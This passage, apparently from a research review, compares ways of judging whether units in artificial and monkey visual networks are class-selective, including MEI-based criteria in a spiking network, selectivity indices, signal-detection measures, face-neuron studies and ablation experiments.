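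| Variant | Codes per batch (K) | Codes kept (k) | Quantised | Updates per 1,000 presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 | No | 100 |
| TT-s | 5 | 1 | Yes | 200 |
| TT-b | 25 | 5 | Yes | 40 |

TT-s updates often, using one image each time, while TT-b updates rarely, using five. The variants therefore differ in how quickly they converge on a region of the latent space, but they share an algorithm and a generator, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. However, Pospelov and colleagues note that an unrelated search method from the Nevergrad software library often found the same images.

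That search, called Portfolio, combines CMA with two other algorithms and was the best of the alternatives that Pospelov and colleagues tried. The PROTES variants reached activations equal to Portfolio's or 10–20% higher, and ran three to five times faster. They also needed fewer presentations to reach a high activation, which matters more than running time for living neurons. But the plotted comparison covers only one unit in the first spiking layer, and Pospelov and colleagues say that the superiority of tensor-train methods for this task needs further examination.

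The general benchmarks are of limited use here. Batsheva and colleagues report that PROTES got the best result on 19 of 20 test problems, but that count includes ties. An earlier tensor-train method reached the same value, to the two digits given, on all ten standard mathematical functions. The other ten problems concerned binary optimisation and control, so none of the 20 involved a unit's activation. *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026) has since applied PROTES to problems in which every variable is binary, as in the quantised latent code.

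Pospelov and colleagues expect tensor trains to suit activation maximisation because neither artificial nor living networks have the resources to encode exponentially many special places in image space. They treat this as a conjecture for living neurons. PROTES does not require the activation function to have low rank, because the tensor train represents the search distribution. A distribution concentrated on a single code has rank 1, however complicated the unit's responses to other codes are. Low rank matters more during the search, when the train has to represent several promising regions at once.

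### The composite criterion

To decide whether a unit was selective for a class, the group required three conditions together:

- Stability: the MEIs from all three search variants have the same top class.
- Confidence: the probability of the top class is at least 75%.
- Activation: the unit's activity is at least 75% of the maximum possible.

Of the four invented units in the earlier worked example, only unit A meets all three conditions. Unit B fails on confidence, unit C on stability and unit D on activation, so dropping any one condition would let another unit pass.

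The stability condition clearly applies to all three MEIs. The other two conditions, as worded, could require 75% from every MEI, from only the best one, or from the average. A unit whose three MEIs gave "horse" probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 would pass if the average (0.78) had to reach 75%, but fail if every image did.

### Selectivity by layer and stage of training

At epoch 5, the MEIs were not specific to any class. By epoch 700, the last spiking layers had a sharp peak of low-entropy MEIs, and the classifier already associated most units' MEIs with a particular class in the middle of the network. The classifier also improved between those epochs, so part of the fall in entropy may come from the classifier rather than the units.

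The differences between layers at epoch 700 are better evidence for the method. The same classifier labelled the MEIs from every layer, so its training alone cannot explain why deep units had lower entropy than units in earlier layers. The MEIs also look more like objects in deeper layers. Those from the first spiking layer are textures and patches of uniform colour. In an intermediate layer, some MEIs show elongated shapes on blue, resembling ships and airplanes. Others show a vehicle with grass below and sky above. Three other units in that layer have MEIs of brown four-legged animals on grass, often almost mirror-symmetric, with no clear head or tail. In the last spiking layer, deer, frogs and horses are easy to recognise.

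The first version reports a second, smaller peak of low-entropy MEIs in the first spiking layer, which does not fit this progression. The result is averaged over 100 runs of the network to smooth out variation in the spikes. Units in that layer respond to colours and simple patterns, so low entropy there can hardly mean that they detect whole objects.

Most of the units that met the composite criterion were in the final layers. Pospelov and colleagues were surprised to find many in intermediate layers too, "accounting for up to 40% of the total". They plot the fraction of selective units layer by layer, so the 40% is probably a share of the 64 units sampled in a layer, or about 26 units. Highly selective units appeared as early as the third spiking layer, and their example from that layer is the "pink horse" unit.

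Selective units also appeared early in training, while the network's accuracy was still rising. Pospelov and colleagues suggest that the network forms complex representations quickly, then adjusts its weights for the rest of training to carry their information to the output. MEIs produced higher activations as accuracy rose. Many quantities rise during training, so this correlation alone does not show that stronger or more selective units made the network more accurate.

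Layer 3.1, shortly before the final layers, departed from the trend. Strong MEIs appeared there unusually late in training, and they excited their units less than MEIs in neighbouring layers did. The dip occurred with both generators, so a peculiarity of the SN-GAN is unlikely to be the cause. Pospelov and colleagues suggest that the layer may act as a gateway to more specialised layers and keep reorganising during training, or that the searches may have stopped before they found the true MEIs. Longer searches could distinguish between these explanations, since activations should rise substantially if the original searches stopped too early. The first version reported a similar dip at layer 4.1 and mentioned only the limited search as a possible cause.

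The MEIs for a single unit also became more varied with depth. The average distance between their latent codes was about 20% larger in the last spiking layer than in the first. The group's explanation is that a complex concept such as a horse can take many forms in an image, whereas a uniform patch of colour cannot. This variety does not lower top-class agreement as long as the classifier still labels every version a horse. To measure complexity roughly, the group also compressed the MEIs as JPEG and ZIP files. By this measure, the MEIs from the first layers grew more complex during training and then levelled off.

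### Labile units

Pospelov and colleagues call a unit labile if it met the criterion for one class at one stage of training and for a different class at another. Almost no units in the first layers were labile, compared with about 40% in the final layer. This is partly because few units in the first layers met the criterion for any class.

Pospelov and colleagues' main example is a "bird-ship" unit, whose MEIs they show at epochs 40, 100 and 300. The images contain elongated diagonal shapes on a blue or green background, and the predominant class changes between bird and ship. They note that birds and ships lie close together in that part of the latent space. They interpret the high share of labile units in the last layer as a capacity for rapid reconfiguration, in which the final layers combine features from earlier layers in new ways. They compare this to reservoir computing, which trains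 only the output layers.

The bird-ship unit may also have a simpler explanation. The network itself classifies the MEIs, so the classifier changes between epochs along with the unit. The unit could respond to the same diagonal shape throughout training while the classifier's label for that shape switched from "bird" to "ship". Running the MEIs from all three epochs through one fixed classifier would help to distinguish a change in the unit from a change in the label.

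### Limitations that the study acknowledges

Pospelov and colleagues say the quality of their MEIs depends significantly on the image generator. They want to add generators that produce plausible images from a discrete latent space, which PROTES requires. They also advise caution in comparing artificial networks with brains, which are widely thought to learn by different mechanisms. They have not yet done their planned experiments on living neurons.

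The revised preprint still lists tracking MEIs during training as future work, as the first version did, although its results already follow units across epochs. Those results describe when selective units appear, but how the network forms them remains an open question. Pospelov and colleagues plan to investigate this by examining the connection weights between specialised units.

Pospelov and colleagues also recognise that networks may encode information in the joint activity of many units, and that it is unknown how a unit's MEI relates to its contribution to such a population code. The study also does not establish what the selective units do for the network's performance. They propose to inhibit or excite single units, measure the effect on the network, and compare it with the properties of each unit's MEI.

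## The view that selectivity must be measured on labelled images

The composite criterion depends only on a unit's MEIs. Researchers who measure selectivity on labelled images object that a unit "specialised for horses" should respond to most horses and to few other things, so a test has to include images of both. A unit that responds strongly to one horse might not respond to any other horse, or might respond just as strongly to deer.

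The objection also applies to photographs if a researcher looks only at those that activate a unit most. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) warn in *CoSy* that these images reflect only the extreme end of the unit's responses and may not represent its overall behaviour.

### Class means

Suppose a researcher shows a unit 12 photographs, four from each of three classes, and records these activations.

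| Class | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10, 9, 4, 1 | 6.0 |
| Deer | 8, 6, 0, 0 | 3.5 |
| Ship | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the mean activation for the top class with the mean for all the others:

index = (mean for top class − mean for the rest) / (mean for top class + mean for the rest)

The eight photographs of deer and ships have a mean of 2, so the index for horses is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.50. With an index of s, the top-class mean is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the mean for the rest, so 0.50 corresponds to a ratio of 3 and 0.90 to a ratio of 19.

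In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) apply the index to whole channels, averaging each channel's activation over all positions in the image. They say the index ranges from 0 to 1, which is true only if activations cannot be negative. If a channel's mean activation is 6 for its top class and −1 for the other classes, the index is 7/5 = 1.4.

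### The labels of the top images

Other measures use only the photographs that excite the unit most. Precision is the share of those photographs that belong to the most common class. The top three in the example are two horses and a deer, so precision is 0.67. It would be 1.00 for the top two and 0.60 for the top five, so a precision score means little unless the reader knows how many images were used.

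Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, weight each top image by its activation relative to the unit's maximum. The weights in the example are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives horses 1.9/2.7 = 0.70 of the total and deer 0.30. Their index then counts M, the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen fraction of the total, among N images:

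label index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

If the chosen fraction is 0.70, horses alone reach it, so M = 1 and the index is 1. Without the weights, horses would have a share of 0.67, which is below 0.70. If the fraction is 1, every class among the top images counts, so M = 2 and the index is 0.50.

Rafegas and colleagues set the fraction to 1 in their experiments, so the weights had no effect. They took the top 100 images for each unit of VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. More than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer had an index above 0.6, meaning that each unit's top 100 images came from 40 classes or fewer. Rafegas and colleagues consider this very selective, given the number of classes. The standard is looser than it may appear, though, because a unit with 61 ladybirds and one image from each of 39 other classes would have the same index as a unit with two or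 three images from each of 40 classes.

Label entropy does distinguish these cases. It applies the entropy formula to each label's share of the top images. Shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give 0.637 nats, or 0.58 after division by ln 3. Label entropy measures how varied the labels are across several images, not how widely a classifier's probabilities are spread across classes for one MEI.

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) measured label entropy for 24,576 units in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They made 500 pictures of coloured shapes and labelled them with 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each unit, they counted how often each feature appeared in its top 30 pictures, then computed the entropy of the features' shares.

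Each picture has several of these labels, so a unit that responds to only one feature can still have high entropy. Suppose a unit responds only to circles, and its top pictures each show one circle in a random colour and position. "Circle" then makes up a third of the feature count, and the normalised entropy is about 0.8. A unit that responds only to pink circles in the centre would have an entropy of 0.4. Low entropy therefore does not identify units with a single preferred feature, and one of the low-entropy units in the study responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

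### Hits and false alarms

Signal-detection measures treat the unit as a detector that classifies an image as a horse whenever the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of horse images that produce an activation above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a unit that responds equally often to horses and to other things scores 0.

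| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of images above threshold that are horses | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The maximum informedness is 0.63, at the lowest threshold. Recall at perfect precision is the share of horses that excite the unit more than every non-horse does. It is 0.50 here, because two of the four horses excite the unit more than the top non-horse, a deer. A unit with a value of 1, which ranks all horses above all other images, is called localist, or informally a "grandmother cell".

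The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen horse image excites the unit more than a randomly chosen non-horse image. In the example, the horse image produces the stronger response in 27 of the 32 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. A unit whose response did not depend on class would score about 0.50.

A hit rate can also be used to count the classes a unit responds to. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) use Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of ten kinds of clothing, and count a unit as responding to a class if more than 400 of the class's test images, roughly 40%, produce any activation in the unit. Units in their standard network mostly responded to one class, while those in networks modelled on the branches of living neurons mostly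 responded to several. By the same rule, the unit in the example responds to horses (100%) and deer (50%) but not to ships (25%).

### What an MEI's class probabilities leave out

Suppose a search for this unit's MEI ends at a horse with an activation of 12, and the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.98. The confidence and entropy would be the same if the unit had not responded to the last three horses in the table, or if it had responded to every deer with an activation of 9. Confidence and entropy therefore cannot be used to calculate the class means, hit rate, false-alarm rate, informedness or AUC, which all depend on the unit's responses to a range of images.

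Precision is the closest equivalent. An MEI resembles a top image labelled by a classifier instead of a person, and stability over three searches resembles precision among three top images. The resemblance is limited because all three searches may reach the same maximum, while the top photographs in a dataset are separate examples. Even perfect precision would leave the hit rate unknown.

A search records the unit's activation for every image it tries, so a researcher could classify all those images and estimate hit and false-alarm rates from them. But because the search concentrates on images that excite the unit, images from random latent codes would make a fairer sample.

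### The measures compared on AlexNet

Two papers applied these measures to the same units in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012: *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020). They tested 233 channels in the last convolutional layer, conv5, and units in the next two layers, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. They used only the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, which should, if anything, make the units look more selective.

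The 2019 paper reports the following averages, with precision computed over the top 100 images.

| Average score | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index, top class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Class selectivity index, second class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Recall at perfect precision | below 0.0025 | below 0.0025 | below 0.0025 |

Most units in fc6 and fc7 appear highly selective when measured by the class selectivity index, but hardly any do when measured by recall at perfect precision. The measures also do not rank units similarly. In the 2020 paper, the correlation between precision and the class selectivity index is 0.38, and each has a correlation of about 0.15 with maximum informedness.

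Unit 1199 in fc6 illustrates how precision can overstate selectivity. Of the 60 photographs that excited it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which gives it a precision of 0.98. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2015, called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. But the test set contained 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies, so the 59 were only 5% of the class, and 72 others produced no activation at all. With a class of that size, even a precision of 1 over 60 images would guarantee a hit rate of only 5%.

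The class selectivity index is misleading for different reasons. Many units output zero for most images, which pulls their mean activation for the other classes towards zero and the index towards 1. Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case with ten classes of 100 images each, in which a unit responds to a single image. Its index is 1, the same as for a unit that responds strongly to all 100 images of one class and to nothing else. The index can also be too low. If a unit responds strongly to every class but always slightly more to one, its index can be only 0.06, even though the images of that class rank above all the others.

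With 1,000 classes, a unit can have a high index for more than one class. Suppose two classes have a mean of 10 and the other 998 have a mean of 0.5. Both of the two classes have an index of 0.90, because each barely raises the mean of the 999 classes that the other is compared with. This happens in real units, such as unit 0 in fc7, which has an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". The most common class among that unit's top images is "orangutan", with a precision of 0.14.

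### How strict the standard should be

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. The highest recall at perfect precision they found there was 0.08, for another butterfly unit. However, AlexNet's output units also score low on this measure before the softmax, even though each one's job is to detect a class. Their average in the 2019 paper was only about 0.05. The output unit for "goldfinch" scored 0.084 before the softmax and 0.952 after it.

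The softmax makes such a difference because it compares classes within each image. A photograph of a similar bird may produce a high "goldfinch" logit, but the logit for the bird's own class is usually higher, so the goldfinch probability stays low. A hidden unit's activation is not corrected in this way. A low recall at perfect precision therefore shows that a unit cannot identify a class on its own, which is also true of the class units before the softmax.

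Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of images above the threshold that are not of the unit's class, rather than the share of images outside the class that are above the threshold. The highest maximum informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for Monarch butterflies. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 1, at most 9% of the roughly 720,000 photographs of other things were above the threshold. Nine percent is about 65,000 photographs, compared with at most 1,241 of butterflies, so up to 98% of the images above the threshold could show something else. Gale and colleagues report a rate of over 99% for this unit, which is slightly more than these figures allow.

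That share depends heavily on how rare the class is. In a test with equal numbers of butterflies and other images, at least 92% of the images above the same threshold would be butterflies. The unit separates butterflies from other images well, but it is a poor butterfly detector for a collection where one photograph in 580 shows a butterfly. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology, but they suggest that a reasonable minimum would be more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

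They also tested 49 units that earlier work had identified as bus detectors, seven in VGG-16 and 42 in two versions of GoogLeNet. The earlier work used Network Dissection, which compares outlines of labelled objects with the places where a channel responds. The new test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. On average, every unit responded more strongly to buses than to other images, but no unit had a precision above 0.58 over its top 100 images. One VGG-16 unit was active for 99% of the buses and 64% of the other photographs.

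VGG-16 and one of the GoogLeNets had learned to classify scenes, such as kitchens and forests, so they had no "bus" class. Researchers can still use labelled photographs to test whether a unit in these networks is selective for buses, but the network's class probabilities could only assign the unit's MEI to a type of scene.

### What people see in optimised images

The AlexNet study also compared optimised images with the classes inferred from photographs. The researchers used an image generator to make 100 optimised images for each of 3,299 units in conv5, fc6 and the output layer. They showed each set to at least five of 333 people, who had to decide whether the images had a concrete object, animal or place in common and, if so, name it.

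| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for which at least 80% of people saw a common object | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Agreement with the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Agreement with the top class by the class selectivity index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The agreement figures cover only units that met the 80% standard. For output units, an optimised image that people could interpret almost always showed the right class. In the hidden layers, few units had interpretable images, and people's answers usually differed from the class that the photographs indicated. For one conv5 channel, everyone saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

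This is the best available evidence against reading a hidden unit's class from its optimised images, but it has limits. Only about 11 conv5 channels met the 80% standard, so the agreement figure of 34.1% has a standard error of 14.4 points. The comparison classes came from the single best photograph and from the class selectivity index, which Gale and colleagues themselves consider misleading. People judged the images, and a classifier might have assigned classes to many that they could not interpret.

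### Generated images with known labels

Researchers can also run the test in the opposite direction, using an image generator to produce images of a chosen class and recording how strongly the unit responds. Since the images have labels from the start, this is a labelled-image test and can supply hit rates and class means. It works only if the unit responds to generated images of a class much as it would to photographs of it.

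Kopf and colleagues checked this as part of CoSy, a method for testing verbal descriptions of units. They picked 50 ImageNet classes and used a text-to-image model to generate 50 images of each. In four networks, they compared how strongly each class's output unit responded to the generated images and to photographs. The two sets of responses largely overlapped, and the median was slightly higher for the generated images. The units distinguished generated images of their own class from a varied set of photographs with an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99.

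One of the methods that Kopf and colleagues tested in CoSy, INVERT, gives each hidden unit the label whose photographs the unit separates best from the rest. For 50 units in the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet18, generated images of the chosen label had an average AUC of 0.93 against ordinary photographs. A label derived from photographs can therefore predict responses to generated images well. However, a unit with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when the class is rare, as with the butterfly unit.

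Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, found that most of the units they studied responded more weakly to generated images than to photographs. They studied 64 hidden units in the last layer before the output of a scene classifier. For each of 793 photographs, they generated a counterpart with the same type of scene and list of objects. When the generator had only this text, 42 of the 64 units had a lower average activation for the generated images. When it also started from the photograph, 53 units did.

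Some of the drops in these counts are tiny, and about 32 units would show a drop if there were no systematic difference. The 53 is clearly above that, while the 42 is less striking. Other results in the study are weaker than they look. In one test, Sen Sarma and colleagues selected the units that a photograph had driven to at least 80% of their maximum, then counted how many its generated counterpart also drove that high. The generated image's count could never exceed the photograph's, so photographs inevitably had the higher count in every untied pair.

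A fairer test used units whose assigned concept matched an object in the photograph. These units responded more strongly to the photograph than to the synthetic image in 66% of cases when the image was generated from text alone, and in 74% when generation started from the photograph. Medium JPEG compression of the photographs did not cause a similar drop in activation, so loss of image quality alone probably doesn't explain the weaker response to synthetic images.

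The two studies are compatible because they differ in several ways. Kopf and colleagues tested output units, which are trained to respond to every example of a class. Their generated pictures showed single objects and may have been more typical of the class than many photographs. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested hidden units on cluttered scenes, where a generator can easily omit an object or draw it badly. They also compared matched pairs, which can reveal a small but consistent shift even when the two sets of responses mostly overlap. Generated images therefore seem adequate for a rough test of class selectivity, but hit rates at a fixed threshold could be too low for hidden units.

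### The reply that datasets have gaps

Supporters of optimised images can answer that a test on labelled photographs depends on which photographs it includes. Suppose the researcher adds four zebra photographs to the example, with activations of 12, 11, 9.5 and 7.5. The mean for zebras is 10 and the mean for the other 12 photographs is 3.33, so the class selectivity index is (10 − 3.33) / (10 + 3.33) = 0.50. The score is the same as before, but the unit is now selective for zebras, even though its responses to the original photographs have not changed.

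Such gaps occur in practice. Xiao and Kreiman point out that neuroscientists have often studied selectivity with arbitrarily chosen images from a small number of categories. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues caution that the high-entropy units in CLIP may well prefer features that were missing from the coloured shapes they tested. A search for an MEI might find such a feature.

The reply is strongest against claims that a unit is selective for nothing, or for only one class, because a missing class could overturn either claim. It is weaker against the finding that a unit fails to respond to many members of a class. The 72 Monarch butterflies that did not activate unit 1199 would still be misses however many photographs were added. Searches can also miss classes. The generator that Pospelov and colleagues used can recombine what it learned from CIFAR-10, but it is unlikely to produce a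 convincing zebra.

High selectivity by any of these measures does not show that the network relies on the unit, and experiments that remove selective units have given conflicting results, according to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020).

### Scoring the same units both ways

No published study appears to have scored the same hidden units both by the class probabilities of their MEIs and by their responses to labelled images. The human readings for AlexNet come closest, but they do not include class probabilities. The spiking network that Pospelov and colleagues studied would suit the comparison well, because the CIFAR-10 test photographs would give hit and false-alarm rates for all 576 units.

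The informative units would be those that pass the composite criterion for a class but respond to few photographs of it, and those that fail the criterion but respond to most photographs of the class. If both kinds were rare, an MEI could replace a labelled test in recordings from living neurons.

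## The view that units respond to features and must be tested by intervention

Labelled photographs can show that a unit responds to most horses and to few other things. Some researchers argue that this is not enough to call it a horse unit, for two reasons. First, the unit may respond to a feature that many horses share, such as a curved brown flank, in which case it would respond just as strongly to the same curve on a leather sofa. Second, even a unit that responds only to horses may have no influence on whether the network classifies an image as a horse.

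Either claim can be true without the other, and they need different experiments. Testing the claim about features requires images that show the feature without the class, or the class without the feature. To test the claim about influence, researchers must change the unit itself and then measure the network's output.

### Images that excite face neurons without looking like faces

The inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway, contains "face neurons", which fire more for faces than for other objects. They also fire moderately for clocks and round fruit, but these weaker responses do not seriously threaten the idea that the neurons represent faces as a category. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked for a stronger challenge to that idea, namely images that excite face neurons as much as faces do but that people do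 not see as faces.

They defined face neurons as those scoring above 0.5 on a version of the class selectivity index that compares faces with other objects. They then evolved images for each recording site with Xiao and Kreiman's gradient-free search. Their main analysis covers 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 for neurons that preferred other objects.

The evolved images excited face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One site fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved images.

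Bardon and colleagues then asked people online to judge the images in six experiments, with at least 25 responses per image. When people could describe face-neuron images with any one word, 14% of their answers were "monkey" and only 4% were "face". In another experiment, people picked the best of five categories, so chance was 20%. When "face" was an option, they chose it in 44% of trials with face-neuron images, 27% with the other evolved images and 97% with photographs of faces. When people compared pictures without words, they matched the face-neuron images to dogs slightly more often than to faces.

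In the other three experiments, people were asked directly about faces. They said whether an image contained a face, rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5, and clicked on the mouth. The entropy of the click positions is low when everyone clicks in the same place.

| Images | Share of "yes, a face" | Faceness | Entropy of mouth clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.94 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 0.84 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
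| Evolved for face neurons | 0.19 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 0.11 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The redrawn photographs are the most important control because the image generator cannot produce photorealistic pictures, and people might have missed faces only because it draws them badly. People recognised most of the faces it redrew, so its style explains only part of the low scores.

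The evolved images may also show monkey faces, because people often wrote "monkey". Bardon and colleagues left monkey faces out of the first five experiments to avoid priming people. In the sixth, photographs of monkey faces received average ratings of at least 3, about twice the rating of the face-neuron images. This is evidence against the explanation, although monkeys might see faces where people do not.

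Face neurons' responses followed faceness among natural images, with an average correlation of 0.44. Across all 220 neurons in that analysis, the responses of more face-selective neurons followed faceness more closely, even among objects without faces. The evolved images were an exception because they evoked high firing rates but were rated low in faceness. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces but not exclusive to them.

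Labelled photographs and MEIs would therefore lead to different classifications of these neurons. All of them are selective for faces when tested with photographs. If the share of people choosing "face" stood in for a classifier's confidence, the average of 44% would be well below the 75% that Pospelov and colleagues require. The low share might be an advantage of MEIs, since the neurons do respond to more than faces, but it would also hide their preference for faces over other objects in natural images.

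### Which features the categories share

A neuron's response to an unexpected object does not by itself show which feature caused it. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, studied this problem in regions of monkey cortex that respond more to bodies than to objects. They recorded responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey in different poses. For each recording site, they trained a model to predict the site's responses from an image classifier's features, giving each feature a weight.

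The model was trained only on bodies, but its predictions for objects correlated significantly with the recorded responses at about 94% of sites in one region and 95% in the other. Some of the objects were chosen because the model predicted extreme responses to them, which makes a correlation easier to detect. Still, the model could predict responses to objects only if some of the same features affected responses to both.

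To find those features, Lappe and colleagues paired each exciting object with the body picture most similar to it from the neuron's point of view. If a_i and b_i are the strengths of feature i in the two pictures and w_i is its weight for the neuron, the similarity is

s = Σ (w_i a_i)(w_i b_i) / (‖wa‖ · ‖wb‖)

where wa and wb are the lists of weighted feature strengths. Suppose an object has strengths of 3, 0 and 4 for three features, and a body has 3, 5 and 0. With equal weights their similarity is only 0.31. With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0, it rises to 0.95, because the neuron is almost indifferent to the features on which the pictures differ.

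Lappe and colleagues then highlighted the parts of both pictures that contained the shared features. Long parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, and other parts matched tails, heads or torsos. Some neurons responded to stubby objects, which matched monkeys in a crouch. For some objects that excited the neurons, the method found no similar body picture, perhaps because the model had missed a feature. The highlights also depend on the model, and Lappe and colleagues suggest testing them by showing the highlighted fragments to the animals.

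Studies of face neurons also suggest that neurons respond to features. Face neurons tend to respond more strongly to objects in which people see illusory faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) attributes this mainly to single parts and local features, such as the dark holes in a belt, which need not be arranged like a face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) tested neurons with photographs that mixed the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different monkeys. The neurons responded mostly to individual features, with little preference for particular combinations.

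The question is not settled for the brain. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, report that category-selective neurons are also sensitive to the usual relationships between objects, so a list of each object's own features would not fully describe what these neurons respond to. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) sets out a rival theory in which the brain first determines whether an image is a face and only then analyses its details with specialised mechanisms. Lappe and colleagues cite an earlier version of that study as a challenge to the idea that face neurons use the same code for faces and other objects.

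### Testing a description with generated images

If class labels are too coarse to describe a neuron, a sentence about visual features may describe it better, provided the sentence can be tested. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated such a test for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area.

They worked with "digital twins", models trained to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows.

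1. Run 1.2 million photographs through the digital twin and select the 15 with the highest predicted responses.
2. Have a language model summarise detailed captions of those photographs as a hypothesis about what excites the neuron.
3. Generate new images from the hypothesis with a text-to-image model.
4. Shift, rotate and rescale the images to suit the neuron, and predict its responses with the digital twin.

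For neurons with enough baseline activity, Lad and colleagues also tested hypotheses about what suppresses them, using the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses. A hypothesis passed if the neuron's response to the best generated image fell in an extreme part of the range of its responses to natural photographs.

| Test | Generated images | Random images, also adjusted |
|---|---|---|
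| V4, response above the 95th percentile | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, response below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Taking the best of several images makes the test easier. The best of ten random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile for 40% of neurons, so the comparison is fair only if the random baseline had as many attempts. But the generated images exceeded the 99th percentile for 84.4% of V4 neurons, and the best of ten random photographs would do so for only about 10%, so the hypotheses clearly contain information about what excites the neurons.

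They are weaker evidence that neurons respond to features rather than categories. Lad and colleagues instructed the language model to use concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form", and to avoid abstract ones, such as "an eye", so the wording of the hypotheses partly reflects the instructions. Lad and colleagues also did not show the generated images to any animals, and they note that the digital twins, the language model and the image generator may share biases from similar training images.

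### Removing units and training against selectivity

Knowing what excites a unit does not show whether the unit affects the network's decisions. The simplest test is ablation, which usually means setting the unit's output to zero and measuring the change in the network's accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that early results disagreed. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used ablation and other techniques and found that networks with more class-selective units generalised to new images no better, and sometimes worse. Amjad and colleagues obtained similar results when they removed single units, but selectivity appeared to be useful when they removed units cumulatively.

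Also in 2018, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a class-selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class the unit preferred. Accuracy for other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Measuring only overall accuracy can therefore miss a unit's effect.

Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. Ablation cannot answer this, because it removes a unit from a network that developed with the unit in place. They therefore changed the training, adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

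loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean class selectivity index)

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The loss averages the selectivity index over the channels in each hidden convolutional layer and then over layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.60 to 0.68.

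Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. They used ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. With α = −1, the mean index of ResNet18 fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12, but accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Reducing ResNet20's selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

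Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward and was about 25% at α = 5.

The penalty might have spread selectivity over combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of that combination also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. In late layers, where Pospelov and colleagues found most of their selective units, the joint activity of units may therefore still separate the classes when individual units do not.

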